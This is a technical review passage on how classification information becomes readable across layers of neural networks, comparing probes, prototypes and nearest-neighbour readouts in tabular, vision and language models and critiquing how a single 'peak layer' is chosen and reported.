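Both models lose more performance than the neural network, which Biloš and colleagues count as confirmation. But XGBoost uses no distances between rows, and it loses more than either model when hub labels are flipped. Its drop under the rank attack is even more surprising, because decision trees depend only on the order of the values. A cube-root transformation, which also preserves order, did not reduce XGBoost's performance. The rank attack must therefore change something besides the spacing between values, perhaps by ranking context and query rows separately. Neither the label flips nor the rank attack is good evidence for a particular readout.

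### Figures that do not fit together

Several of the study's published figures contradict each other, and some of them affect how we should interpret the readouts.

The most important discrepancy is in kNN's agreement with the model's predictions at L9 of TabPFNv2. With five neighbours, agreement is 56% in one table and 77% in another, for what appears to be the same measurement. The tables use different numbers of seeds, but that can't explain a 21-point gap. The first table also has the same figure for L9 and L11, so its L9 figure may come from the wrong layer. If 77% is correct, the neighbours at L9 are far more informative than the study's discussion implies, and much of kNN's failure is specific to the last layer.

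Prototypes at L11 of TabPFNv2 score 52.3%, but the average fell to 30.5% when Biloš and colleagues picked the layer with the highest held-out accuracy for each dataset. They must have picked layers using different rows from the ones they scored, because choosing the best of several layers, L11 among them, cannot lower accuracy below L11's on the rows used to choose. The median choice was L0, which suggests that they used held-out context rows. At L0, those rows' label cells still contain their own labels almost directly, so prototypes would classify them very accurately and then fail on the queries.

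For TabICLv2, the probe's peak is listed in a summary table as early, between L2 and L4. But the probe scores 85.9% at L11, so an earlier peak would have to be even higher and nearly match native accuracy. L2 to L4 may instead be where the probe's curve levels off. The kNN readout clearly peaks late, with a median peak at L10 and a peak at L10 or L11 on 27 of the 49 datasets.

The remaining problems affect the interventions:

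- Biloš and colleagues disabled the MLP in each block of TabPFNv2 and retrained the probe at L9. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points for L10 and 2.9 points for L11, but neither block can affect L9, which comes before them. Drops of up to about three points in this experiment may therefore be noise.
- For uniform attention in the first two main blocks of TabICLv2, the median loss is 1.3 points, yet the same row says that all 49 datasets stayed within one point.
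- At L9 of TabPFNv2, the largest attention weight averages 0.925 and the entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread, averages 1.76. With at most 1,600 context rows, weights that concentrated would have an average entropy below about 0.8 if measured in natural units, or 1.2 in bits. The two averages must describe different sets of weights, so attention at L9 may be less sharp than the first figure suggests.

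These errors don't change the clearest result, which is that simple readouts fitted to context rows work at the last layer of TabICLv2 but not at that of TabPFNv2. The study's account of where TabPFNv2 forms its classes is much less well supported, because it depends on the probe curve and on a kNN figure with two published values.

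## Naming the layer: onset, jump, peak and prediction depth

Studies often reduce an accuracy-by-layer curve to a single layer. There are several ways to choose that layer, and they can give results nine layers apart on the same curve.

### The curves of Mitra

Mitra is the third tabular model in the study by Biloš and colleagues. Like TabPFNv2, it has 12 blocks and keeps a separate vector for every cell, but it stores each row's label in a slot of its own. Biloš and colleagues averaged the cell vectors of each row, leaving out the label slot, and fitted all three readouts to the result. The probe is a logistic regression on standardised activations, and kNN uses five neighbours and cosine distance. These are the accuracies in percent for two releases of the model, averaged over 45 datasets:

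| Layer | v1 probe | v1 prototypes | v1 kNN | v1.1 probe | v1.1 prototypes | v1.1 kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 57.6 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| L2 | 68.1 | 65.2 | 69.0 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| L3 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| L4 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 67.2 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| L5 | 73.1 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 75.6 |
| L6 | 75.2 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 76.1 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
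| L7 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 73.7 | 76.4 |
| L8 | 77.1 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 72.3 | 75.4 |
| L9 | 77.7 | 74.2 | 75.9 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 75.5 |
| L10 | 71.8 | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| L11 | 75.3 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 65.7 |
| L12 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 64.6 | 68.8 |

Native accuracy on these datasets is 82.7% for version 1 and 82.5% for version 1.1.

### Summaries that pick one layer

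Write a_ℓ for a readout's accuracy at layer ℓ. Four common summaries are:

- onset: the first layer where a_ℓ reaches a chosen threshold
- largest gain, or jump: the layer where a_ℓ − a_{ℓ−1} is greatest
- first layer within a margin: the first layer where a_ℓ is no more than a chosen amount below the highest accuracy
- peak: the layer where a_ℓ is highest

With a threshold of 70% and a margin of two points, Mitra's curves give:

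| Summary | v1 probe | v1 prototypes | v1 kNN | v1.1 probe | v1.1 prototypes | v1.1 kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | L2 | L2 | L2 | L3 | L3 | L3 |
| Onset | L4 | L5 | L4 | L5 | L5 | L5 |
| First within margin | L7 | L6 | L6 | L7 | L5 | L5 |
| Peak | L9 | L7 | L11 | L9 | L7 | L7 |

The three readouts agree completely on the largest gain and almost completely on the onset. They disagree most on the peak, which falls at a different layer for each readout in version 1.

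The onset depends heavily on the threshold. At 65%, it is L2 for every readout in version 1 and L3 for every readout in version 1.1. At 75%, in version 1.1, the probe reaches the threshold at L6 and kNN at L5, but prototypes never do, because their highest accuracy is 73.7%. A single absolute threshold therefore disadvantages readouts with lower peak accuracy. Setting the threshold halfway between each curve's lowest and highest accuracy avoids this, and on Mitra it gives L2 and L3 again. Effective depth, which Galanti and colleagues define for prototypes, is also an onset, so it depends on a threshold.

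Finding the largest gain requires no threshold, but calculating the gain at the first layer requires a score for the input. Mitra's table has no row for the input, so the gain at L1 is unknown. On the raw tables of the full 49 datasets, kNN scored 77.2%, higher than at any layer of Mitra. The raw-table and Mitra scores come from slightly different datasets and distances, but the gap between the raw table and L1 is far too large for those differences to explain. Averaging a row's cell vectors probably hides much of the class structure in the early layers. If so, the gain at L2 or L3 partly shows where the averaged vector becomes informative, rather than where the classes first separate.

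Confusing the jump with the peak leads to wrong descriptions. Biloš and colleagues describe Mitra as having a late jump like TabPFNv2's, but Mitra's jump is early and only its peak is late. At L9 its probe gains just 0.6 points in version 1 and 1.0 in version 1.1. They also list L9 as the probe's peak in TabPFNv2, although the jump occurs there and accuracy is slightly higher at L10. The two models' layer numbers may not match either. Mitra's table starts at L1 and TabPFNv2's at L0, so "L9" is apparently Mitra's ninth block and TabPFNv2's tenth.

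Peak and largest gain can even put two tasks in opposite orders. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, probed seven versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, each trained on a different language. One task was to predict a word's part of speech when it has its most frequent tag, and another was to do so when it has a less usual one. Averaged over the seven models:

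| Summary | Usual tag | Unusual tag |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Largest gain | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Accuracy on unusual tags peaks at a later layer than accuracy on usual tags, but its largest gain comes earlier. The word alone often reveals its usual tag, so the layers have less accuracy to add. Unusual tags depend on context, which the models can first use in the first layer, so the largest gain comes early. Accuracy on these tags then rises slowly for several more layers, which makes the peak later.

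A simple gain can also miss new information if a layer loses something else at the same time. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore tried a second version, which gives the probe both layers at once:

accuracy on layers ℓ and ℓ−1 together − accuracy on layer ℓ−1 alone

The results barely changed, so the simpler difference was adequate here. With either version, the largest gains came in the first few layers.

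### Averages over the layers

Another approach is to use the whole curve and compute an average layer. The simplest version weights each layer by its accuracy:

Σ ℓ a_ℓ / Σ a_ℓ

For Mitra, this gives between 6.6 and 6.8 for all six curves. The agreement means very little, because a flat curve over twelve layers would give 6.5. Most of each layer's weight comes from a level of accuracy that every layer reaches.

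Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, reduce this problem by subtracting the score of the lowest layer before averaging, and call the result the centre of mass. On Mitra it ranges from 7.1 to 7.3, which is still close to the value of exactly 7 it would have if accuracy were lowest at L1 and equally high at all the other layers. A property that becomes readable early and stays readable has a centre of mass near the middle of the network, even if nothing in particular happens there.

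The measure is more useful for comparing many properties in the same network. Tikhomirova and Wulff predicted 58 properties of words, such as frequency and emotional tone, from each layer of ten language models. Properties of word usage had lower centres of mass than emotional and sensory ones. The models largely shared this order, with rank correlations above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. The curves were flat, with large parts of the network at 80–90% of the peak, so small shifts in the average can be reproducible even when the exact location of the peak is not very informative.

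Two older averages come from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. For the centre of gravity, a probe receives a weighted mixture of all the layers and learns the weights s_ℓ, which add up to 1. The measure is the average layer under those weights:

Σ ℓ s_ℓ

The expected layer uses gains instead. A series of probes each receives all layers up to ℓ, and Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available:

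Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

In the 24-layer version of BERT, the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20, but the gains were concentrated in layers 1 to 7. The two measures differ because the centre of gravity reflects which layers a probe weights most heavily when it has access to all of them, while the expected layer reflects where the gains occur.

The expected layer can fail badly on an ordinary curve, where each probe sees only one layer, because accuracy can fall from one layer to the next. Starting from L1, the probe on Mitra version 1 loses half of its earlier gains at L10 and L12, and the formula gives layer −3.9. Kunz and Kuhlmann count losses as zero when they calculate each layer's share of the total gain. With the same correction, the expected layer for Mitra's probe is 4.8 in version 1 and 3.6 in version 1.1. Both are well below the centres of mass, 7.2 and 7.3, so Mitra shows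 the same early-versus-late contrast as BERT.

Tenney and colleagues found that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system: parts of speech, then parsing, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). But the order depends on the method. When *Probing via Prompting* computed the centre of gravity from the attention heads each task needs, semantic roles and coreference both came before parts of speech. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the traditional order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but when it examined parts of speech more closely, the information was spread over more layers than the peak suggested.

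The order is less certain in newer models. An earlier version of Li and Subramani's 25-model study, released in 2025 as *Echoes of BERT*, reported the traditional order in recent models such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 as well as in BERT. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 doesn't mention this result. It reports that word identity is prominent early and weakens with depth, while inflection is linearly readable throughout. A single layer number is a poor description of a property that is readable at every layer.

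### How uncertain is a peak?

On a flat curve, small errors decide which layer scores highest. Suppose one of five layers is truly 0.5 points better than the other four, which are equal. If each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best layer scores highest only about a third of the time.

Mitra has a plateau of this kind from L7 to L9, where every readout is within two points of its own peak in both versions. In version 1, the three readouts peak at different layers, but kNN is only 0.6 points better at L11 than at L7, and prototypes are only 0.9 points better at L7 than at L9, so the difference between their peak layers could easily be noise. The evidence that the probe does better at L9 than at L7 is somewhat stronger, since the gap is 1.8 points in one version and 1.3 in the other.

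As with shared test images, we should pair the scores when judging such a difference, here by dataset. Accuracy in this benchmark has a standard deviation of about 15 points across datasets. If we treated the averages at L7 and L11 as independent, their difference would have a standard error of 15 × √(2/45) = 3.2 points. But a hard dataset is usually hard at both layers. If the differences within datasets had a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error would be only 4/√45 = 0.6 points. Even then, kNN's advantage at L11 would be just one standard error.

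A bootstrap extends this to all the layers at once:

1. Draw 45 datasets at random from the original 45, allowing repeats.
2. Average the curves of the drawn datasets, using the same draw for every layer and readout.
3. Record the peak of each average curve.
4. Repeat several thousand times and count how often each layer is the peak.

It is better to report these counts than an interval of layers. If kNN peaked at L7 in half of the draws and at L11 in the other half, an interval from L7 to L11 would include L10, where its accuracy is 6.5 points below the peak. To compare readouts, we can also record how far apart their peaks are in each draw.

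This bootstrap accounts only for the choice of datasets, not for variation between trained networks. The kNN peak moves from L11 in Mitra version 1 to L7 in version 1.1, mainly because accuracy recovers at L11 only in version 1.

The choice of score can also move a peak. Tikhomirova and Wulff measured both the raw score and selectivity, which is the raw score minus the score on shuffled labels. In the five models that read the words on both sides of a target word, about 30% of the raw-score peaks fell in the last fifth of the layers, compared with only 7% of the selectivity peaks.

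### Different datasets can have different peaks

An average curve can peak at a layer that isn't the best for any dataset. Suppose a network has three layers and we test it on two datasets:

| Layer | Dataset A | Dataset B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The average over datasets A and B peaks at layer 2, but A peaks at layer 1 and B at layer 3. Layer 2 is still a sensible choice if we need one layer for both datasets, but the average peak doesn't show that the network forms its classes there.

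Averaging can also turn jumps into a gentle slope. If accuracy jumped by 30 points on every dataset, but at layers spread evenly over nine blocks, the average would rise by only 3.3 points per block. Averaging is less likely to turn gentle slopes into a jump, since a jump as large as the 31 points in TabPFNv2's average requires many datasets to improve at the same block.

Biloš and colleagues report that kNN on TabICLv2 peaks in the first two blocks on six datasets, in the last two on 27, and somewhere in between on 16. The average kNN curve, which is nearly flat and peaks at L11, does not show this spread.

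Averages over models have the same problem. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's study, the average peak of 6.1 for unusual tags combines peaks ranging from layer 4 in the Finnish model to layer 11 in the German one. They warn that their results are not robust across models, and they can't attribute the differences to the languages because the models also differ in training data and other details.

### Prediction depth for a single input

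The same reasoning can be applied to each input separately, giving every input its own layer. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced this measure, called prediction depth, in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They store the training set's representations at many sites, from the input to the final output probabilities, and classify each image at every site by a vote among its 30 nearest neighbours. The prediction depth is the first layer at which the neighbours' vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer.

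For example, suppose an image gets these votes:

| Layer | 0 (input) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | ship | truck | ship | truck | truck | truck |

If the network's answer is "truck", the prediction depth is 3. It isn't 1, even though the vote at layer 1 matched, because the vote changed at layer 2. The definition doesn't use the true label, so images the network misclassifies also have a prediction depth.

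Baldock and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers on four image datasets. An image's prediction depth was similar when they retrained the same architecture from a different random initialization. Prediction depth was also correlated between architectures, more strongly between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the fully connected one. Images with a low prediction depth tended to be typical of their class, and those with the highest were often mislabelled or confusing.

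Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different parts of each dataset and recorded each image's prediction depth in the networks that hadn't trained on it. Networks were more likely to classify an image correctly, and to agree with each other, when its prediction depth was low. They also tended to learn these images earlier in training. Prediction depth is therefore a useful measure of difficulty, but like any readout, it doesn't show that the later layers do nothing for an easy image.

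*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) uses prediction depth in DifficultyEyes, an interactive tool for examining individual images. The paper compares prediction depth with two other measures of difficulty: how often an image's nearest neighbours in pixel space have a different label, and how often human annotators disagree with the official label. Its example is a VGG16 network with 89.9% accuracy on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people.

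Some images were easy for people and typical in their pixels but had a high prediction depth. These often had cluttered backgrounds or other unexpected features. In one group, the network misclassified aeroplanes, and the neighbouring images suggested that it confused a vapour trail with a bird's neck or leg. The network also misclassified some images with a low prediction depth. For example, it classified a truck without a cabin as a ship, although the image had a very low depth.

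Meng and colleagues also found cat images whose neighbours voted "cat" at several inner layers, although the network's final answer was something else. These images have a high prediction depth because the definition compares the votes with the final answer, so the high depth doesn't mean the correct class was hard to read. Meng and colleagues present such cases as starting points for investigation, not as tested explanations.

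Prediction depth works only if the nearest-neighbour vote eventually matches the network's prediction. In the last block of TabPFNv2, kNN agrees with the model on only about half of the rows, so the other half would have no prediction depth within the blocks. Baldock and colleagues avoid this by including the output probabilities as a final site, but those rows would then all get the maximum depth, regardless of their kNN results in earlier blocks.

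Mitra has a milder form of the problem. In version 1, kNN agrees with the model's own predictions on 84.5% of rows at L7, 75.0% at L10 and 77.7% at L12. A row whose vote differs at L10 can't have a prediction depth of L10 or lower, so at most 75% of rows can have settled by then, even though 84.5% matched at L7. One poor layer late in the network can therefore raise the prediction depth of many inputs.

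### Which summary to use

To compare readouts, the safest choice is to list all the layers within a stated margin of each peak, next to the full curves. For Mitra with a margin of two points, this gives L7 to L9 for the probe in both versions, and a wider range that includes those layers for the other readouts. Other questions need other summaries:

| Question | Summary | What to report with it |
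|---|---|---|
| By which layer can a readout reach a required accuracy? | Onset | The reason for the threshold, and the result for a second one |
| Which layer improves a readout most? | Largest gain | The input's score and the next-largest gain |
| Which layer should supply features for a new classifier? | Peak, chosen on validation data | Paired differences and the bootstrap counts |
| How early could we stop without losing much accuracy? | First layer within a margin | The margin and any later drops |
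| Do several networks make properties readable in the same order? | Centre of mass or expected layer | The formula, the treatment of losses and the order by peak |
| When do the neighbours of one input settle on the network's answer? | Prediction depth | The value of *k* and the share of inputs that never settle |

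## Why the peak layer differs between architectures and training objectives

A readout's accuracy peaks at the last layer of some networks and near the middle of others. Some of the evidence about why comes from interventions, in which researchers change one thing, such as layer width, and train or test the network again. The rest comes from comparisons of existing networks, which differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to tell which difference matters.

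### The early expectation of a steady rise

In 2016, Alain and Bengio found that linear separability rose almost steadily with depth in convolutional networks. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell at 15 of the 16 blocks. It rose by one percentage point at the eighth block, where the feature maps shrink from 28 by 28 positions to 14 by 14. The pattern was similar in Inception v3, another large image classifier.

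The last layer of a classification network is itself a linear classifier, so training directly rewards linear separability in the layer just before it. Separability in earlier layers arises only as a by-product, because the training objective doesn't directly reward it there.

The steady rise has held up fairly well for image classifiers tested on the classes they learned, but not for language models, image generators, or image classifiers tested on unfamiliar classes. Odonnat and colleagues point out that the last layer may well be the best in a network trained for a single task, but that there is no reason to expect this in a network trained for general use.

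### Depth, width and the number of classes

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) tested several causes by training fully connected networks, ResNets and VGGs (convolutional networks without shortcut connections) on small photographs, varying one factor at a time. For each network, they recorded the first layer where a linear probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy, and they call the remaining layers the tunnel. This onset layer is more informative here than the peak layer because the probe's accuracy hardly changes afterwards.

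Making a network deeper lengthened only the tunnel. The tunnel began at layer 4 in the fully connected networks, whatever their total depth, and at layer 7 in both VGG-16 and VGG-19. As a share of total depth, the onset therefore falls from 44% in VGG-16 to 37% in VGG-19.

Width had a small effect. These are the onset layers on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Quarter width | Normal width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
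| VGG-16 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet18 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| ResNet34 | 24 | 20 | 24 |

Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that wider networks need fewer layers to separate the classes, with ResNet34 as an exception. The evidence is weak, because the number of layers needed also varies between experiments at the same width. For ResNet34 at its normal width, the paper reports layer 20 in one experiment and 21 in another on CIFAR-10, and layers 29 and 31 on CIFAR-100.

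The number of classes has a more consistent effect. Training on only 30% of a dataset's classes made the onset earlier in all six combinations of network and dataset, usually by one or two layers. However, this doesn't explain the large gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ResNet34 reached the threshold at layer 30 with 30 of the CIFAR-100 classes and at layer 31 with all 100, but at layer 21 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100's finer distinctions between classes, or its fewer images of each class, probably account for most of the gap.

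The onset also comes much later in ResNet34 than in VGG-19, at 59% of the depth compared with 37%. ResNet34's shortcut connections are the obvious difference and might explain the delay, but the two designs differ in other ways too. Alain and Bengio's 128-layer network shows that a shortcut can change where the useful layers are, since the half that it bypassed carried no useful signal.

The weights of the tunnel layers change little during training, but the network's performance still deteriorated significantly when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their initial values.

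### A sudden change in ResNet152 and a gradual one in a vision transformer

Nearest neighbours can show a very different pattern across layers. Doimo's thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), extends the 2020 paper *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*. Doimo used 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes, and measured the neighbourhood overlap with the labels at each layer, using 30 neighbours. Randomly scattered photographs would have an overlap of about 0.003.

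In ResNet152, most of the increase comes at the very end:

| Layer of ResNet152 | Overlap with the labels |
|---|---|
| 142 | 0.10 |
| 145 | 0.2 |
| 148 | 0.5 |
| 151 | 0.7 |
| 153 (output) | 0.83 |

Doimo compares this late rise to nucleation, the process in which crystals suddenly form in a liquid. The rise also appeared in the other convolutional networks he tested, and it was more abrupt and relatively closer to the output in the deeper ones.

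In a vision transformer with 24 blocks, the overlap rises much more gradually than in ResNet152. It is about 0.4 by block 12, levels off near 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and ends at 0.75. Part of the difference comes from how we count depth. Each transformer block contains an attention step and two fully connected layers, so even a few blocks do a lot of processing. But this can't explain why the overlap is 0.4 halfway through the transformer and only 0.10 more than 90% of the way through ResNet152.

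All the photographs came from the networks' training data, so the final overlap values partly reflect how well each network fitted its training examples. They don't rank the networks by accuracy on new images. For example, VGG19 ends with a higher overlap than the transformer (0.80 against 0.75) but is less accurate on new images (74% against 85%).

Doimo also fitted linear probes to both networks. In ResNet152, the probe's accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost linearly with depth and peaked at the end. The probe curve alone would suggest that the classes separate gradually, while the neighbour curve suggests that they separate within about ten layers.

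Doimo averaged each feature map over its positions for the linear probe but kept every position for the nearest-neighbour readout, which therefore used 200,704 activations at layer 142. Keeping every position can put two photographs of the same breed of dog far apart because one dog is on the left and the other on the right. Averaging over positions would remove much of this difference.

ResNet152 averages its maps just after layer 151, in a step with no trained weights. According to the thesis, this step alone replaced about 69% of each image's 30 nearest neighbours. Pooling may therefore explain part of the difference between the probe and neighbour curves. Running kNN on the averaged maps at every layer would show how much of the sudden rise remains.

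The transformer comparison doesn't have this problem, because both methods used the class token. The probe's accuracy on the 300 classes levelled off around block 18, near the end of the pause in the overlap.

### Intrinsic dimension

Doimo relates these curves to the intrinsic dimension of each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data varies locally. A curled ribbon has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although we need three coordinates to locate each point on it.

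We can estimate it from distances between neighbours. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to r^d. The distance to a point's 2*k*-th neighbour is therefore about 2^(1/d) times the distance to its *k*-th neighbour:

| Intrinsic dimension | Ratio of the two distances |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 1.04 |

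Doimo's method, Gride, finds the value of d that best fits these ratios over all the points. For the network layers, he used the second and fourth neighbours. At the output of ResNet152, which has 1,000 activations, the intrinsic dimension is about 20.

In trained image classifiers, the intrinsic dimension usually rises in the early layers, peaks in the first third of the network and then falls. In an untrained ResNet152 it only falls, from 45 after the first convolution to 18, so training produces the early rise. The overlap with the labels tends to increase where the dimension decreases. In the vision transformer, the pause in overlap near 0.58 coincides with a small rise in dimension from 21 to 23.

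This pattern is suggestive, but the two measures aren't independent, because both come from distances between near neighbours. High dimension also produces hubs, points that are near neighbours of many others, and these can make class structure harder to detect with kNN. In an extreme case, at layer 34 of ResNet152, where the intrinsic dimension peaks, one image is among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images, about 2,500 times the average. The hub images are mostly simple, such as a blob on a plain background.

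The connection between low dimension and class structure also fails in other settings. ResNet152 was hardly any more accurate on classes with a lower intrinsic dimension than on others. In language models, clusters by topic can form while the dimension is still rising (see the section on labels below).

### Density peaks

Neighbourhood overlap describes only the immediate surroundings of each point. To find larger groups, Doimo looked for density peaks, which are regions where points are more crowded than in their surroundings. The method has four steps:

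1. Estimate the density at each point as *k*/(*NV*), where *N* is the number of points and *V* is the volume of a ball that reaches the point's *k*-th neighbour. The volume formula uses the intrinsic dimension, not the number of activations.
2. Treat each point that is denser than its neighbours as a possible peak.
3. Assign every other point to the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
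4. Merge two peaks if the density between them isn't significantly lower than at the peaks themselves.

Doimo formed these clusters without the labels, then used the labels to calculate the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the clusters match the classes exactly and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

The input photographs form two main peaks, roughly the light images and the dark ones. By layer 34 of ResNet152, there is only one peak. Two peaks appear again by layer 97, one mostly animals and the other mostly objects. After layer 142, they split into groups of related classes and then into individual classes.

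Probe curves also level off at earlier layers for broad categories than for specific classes. In ResNet152, a probe for animals against objects levelled off around layer 124, while the probe for the 300 classes was still improving. In the vision transformer, the two probes levelled off at blocks 11 and 18, respectively. Each comparison uses the same network and readout, so the difference in layer comes from the labels alone. Malashin and colleagues found that image classifiers also learn to distinguish broad categories before specific classes during training.

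### Networks trained to predict the next piece

Image GPT (iGPT) is a transformer trained without labels to generate images one pixel at a time. Doimo tested its largest version, with 48 blocks. Its overlap with the ImageNet classes, averaged over the pixel positions, reaches 0.35 around layer 20, then falls to about zero by the output. The peak is almost the same as the 0.37 at the output of AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on the ImageNet labels.

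The overlap is probably highest near the middle of the network because the last layers must specify the next pixel's colour. An image's class may help to predict that pixel, but the final layers don't have to keep the class readable once the network has used it. Intrinsic dimension is consistent with this explanation, since it is similar at the input and the output and has a local minimum near the same depth as the overlap's peak.

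Even at its best layer, iGPT doesn't form clusters that match the 300 classes. The adjusted Rand index is close to zero throughout. A third of an image's nearest neighbours can therefore share its class without the class forming a group of its own. The medium-sized clusters do reflect the broader distinction between animals and objects, since most contain almost exclusively one or the other.

We can't attribute the whole difference between iGPT and the vision transformer to the training objective, because their inputs also differ. iGPT receives images of 64 by 64 pixels with colours reduced to 512 codes, while the vision transformer receives images of 224 by 224 pixels. Doimo also averaged iGPT's tokens but used the vision transformer's class token.

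Skean and colleagues make a broader comparison of objectives. They measured probe accuracy on ImageNet in five vision transformers:

| Model | Training objective | Probe accuracy with depth |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Predict the label | Rises to the end |
| BEiT | Reconstruct hidden patches | Rises to the end |
| MAE | Reconstruct hidden patches | Rises to the end |
| DINOv2 | Match a slowly updated copy of itself on altered images | Rises to the end |
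| AIM | Predict the next patch | Peaks at intermediate layers |

AIM is the only autoregressive model of the five, meaning it predicts each piece from the ones before it. Most large language models are autoregressive too, and their representations also tend to be most useful at intermediate layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that the autoregressive objective drives this pattern, rather than the difference between text and images.

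Their explanation involves compression. They measure how widely the token vectors of one input spread over different directions. If p_i is the share of the total squared activity along direction i, the spread is the entropy

−Σ p_i ln p_i

which is 0 if all the activity lies along one direction and ln 10 ≈ 2.3 if it is divided equally among ten. In Pythia, an autoregressive language model, this entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. AIM has a similar dip, but BERT, which fills in hidden words, stays high throughout. They suggest that the dip removes irrelevant detail and makes the middle layers more useful.

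Their own results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. BERT's intermediate layers also outperformed its last layer, although BERT isn't autoregressive and has no such dip. BEiT and MAE have a similar objective to BERT's but keep improving through the last layer. One important difference is that the vision models were tested on classifying ImageNet photographs, while the language models were tested on a wide range of text tasks.

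Odonnat and colleagues used more datasets, fitting probes to 15 vision transformers on 18 of them, and found a less consistent pattern for vision. The last layer was most often the best, but intermediate layers were better on Quickdraw, a collection of rough drawings, even in DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. They also compared AIMv2, a newer autoregressive model, with a supervised ViT of equal size. Choosing the best site for each dataset instead of the last block's output improved AIMv2 by 1.8 points on average and the ViT by 4.4. If autoregressive training were the main reason that earlier layers do better, we would expect AIMv2 to gain more. These gains come from choosing the site within a block as well as the layer, so they are only indirect evidence about depth.

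The evidence from language models is stronger. Odonnat and colleagues probed nine recent models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families on 24 text classification tasks. Probes performed best at about 70% of the network's depth in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama3 and Gemma3.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes to identify the input token from its representation at each layer, and finds that they do worst around mid-depth. Early layers are close to the current token, and late layers have to specify the next one. The middle layers are the least tied to particular words, which could explain why they are useful when the task concerns the meaning of a whole sentence. But the evidence is only a correlation across layers between token-probe accuracy and task performance. None of these studies trained the same language model with two objectives to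 see whether the peak moved.

### How closely the labels match the training

The most direct evidence about the training objective comes from fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on a new task. Odonnat and colleagues probed a pretrained vision model before and after fine-tuning it on the dataset used for the probes. Before fine-tuning, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer when the dataset's images differed greatly from the original training data. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The architecture and dataset were the same both times, so fine-tuning must have moved the peak.

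Masarczyk and colleagues showed the reverse by training networks on CIFAR-10, then fitting probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, the best layer was the last one before the tunnel, near layer 7 in VGG-19. Training did not move the peak towards the output for these new classes, because the tunnel discards variation that the original ten classes don't need. They measured this with the numerical rank, the number of directions whose singular value (a measure of how much the data varies along that direction) is at least a thousandth of the largest. In VGG-19, the rank falls through the tunnel to about ten, one for each original class.

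Training on fewer classes of CIFAR-100 and probing with CIFAR-10 gave a longer tunnel, and accuracy on the new task began to fall at an earlier layer. This supports the explanation, because changing the original task moved the layer where the new one became harder to read.

Odonnat and colleagues also trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on ones corrupted by blur, snow or other noise. The best layer moved earlier as the corruption worsened. This is another controlled test, but it measures which layer's probe is most robust to corruption, not how well a newly trained probe could separate the corrupted images.

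They also report that choosing a better site helps more on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between a dataset's average error and the gain. This may partly result from measuring the gain in percentage points, since a probe that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point. For the supervised ViT, the best site reduced the error on Flowers102, an easy dataset, from 10.1% to 4.7%, removing more than half of the mistakes. On Infograph, a hard one, the error fell from 76.1% to 68.9%, which is a larger gain in points but removes less than a tenth of the mistakes.

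The choice of labels can move the peak layer from one end of a language model to the other. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama and Mistral models 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. At each layer, they clustered the representations of the last prompt token by density peaks and compared the clusters with the question's subject and the answer's letter.

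Clusters by subject were clearest in the early layers, while clusters by answer appeared in the second half of the network. This makes sense because the subject helps the model process the question, while the last layers must produce the answer letter.

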